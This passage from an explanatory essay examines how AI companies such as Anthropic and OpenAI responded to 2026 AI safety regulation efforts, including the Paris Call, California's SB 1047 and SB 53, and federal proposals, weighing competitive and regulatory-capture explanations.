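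The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, as did ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call has no legal force. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though Google and Meta had signed Trump's accord six weeks earlier.

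Governments answered the 2026 calls for binding rules mainly with more promises, partly by their own choice. Trump had resisted new safety rules, so a company that sincerely wanted a federal law could not have got one from him that autumn.

### Why words and conduct differ

Companies often say they object to a bill's design, not to regulation itself. Anthropic's conduct over SB 1047 supports this, because the company named the changes it wanted and moved towards support when legislators made them. OpenAI reasonably argues that one national standard would be better than many state ones, especially since existing rules use different definitions and thresholds. But in its letter on SB 1047, OpenAI argued that Congress should act instead, and two years later Congress had still not passed an equivalent law. When OpenAI finally wrote its own federal plan, it left out the power to stop a release.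 OpenAI might answer that nobody should block a model based on tests that don't work yet, but then it is unclear what the agency proposed in 2023 would have based its licences on.

Fear of losing to rivals explains some behaviour better. Both companies acknowledge that they lose ground by slowing down (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), and Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is a good reason for a company to do less voluntarily than it asks the law to require, but a bad reason to oppose the law, which would slow its American rivals equally. SB 1047 would have applied to any developer of such models doing business in California, so OpenAI would not have lost ground to Google or Anthropic by supporting it.

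An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei puts the American lead at six to twelve months at most, and the waits he proposes could add up to more than that over six generations. He thinks export controls on chips can protect the lead. If he is wrong, a company could sincerely want a limit on the pace of AI development and still fear a law that slows only American developers.

Critics also suspect that large firms want rules that would keep out small ones. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei called for a slower race while his company was winning it. Khan warns that OpenAI's audits and evaluations could make it more expensive for start-ups to reach the frontier, depending on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays.

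The record mostly counts against the simple version of this theory. Large companies led the opposition to SB 1047, which they would have had little reason to do if such laws protected them, and SB 53 exempts smaller developers from most of its duties. Amodei says he read economic theory on the subject and found the charge basically baseless as critics apply it to AI, though he is not a neutral judge. A different version fits OpenAI and Meta better. Large companies can accept a single, fairly light federal law, and they gain most if it also overrides stricter state laws. OpenAI's plan would do that, and Leading the Future has worked to stop states from passing such laws.

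Anthropic fits this pattern less well, because it has endorsed state bills and paid to defend the politicians who write them. The main evidence that it does fit is its leaked draft. In December, Amodei promised to support state and federal bills or seek to amend them, depending on how well they match his five principles. Lawmakers can now hold him to that fairly specific list.
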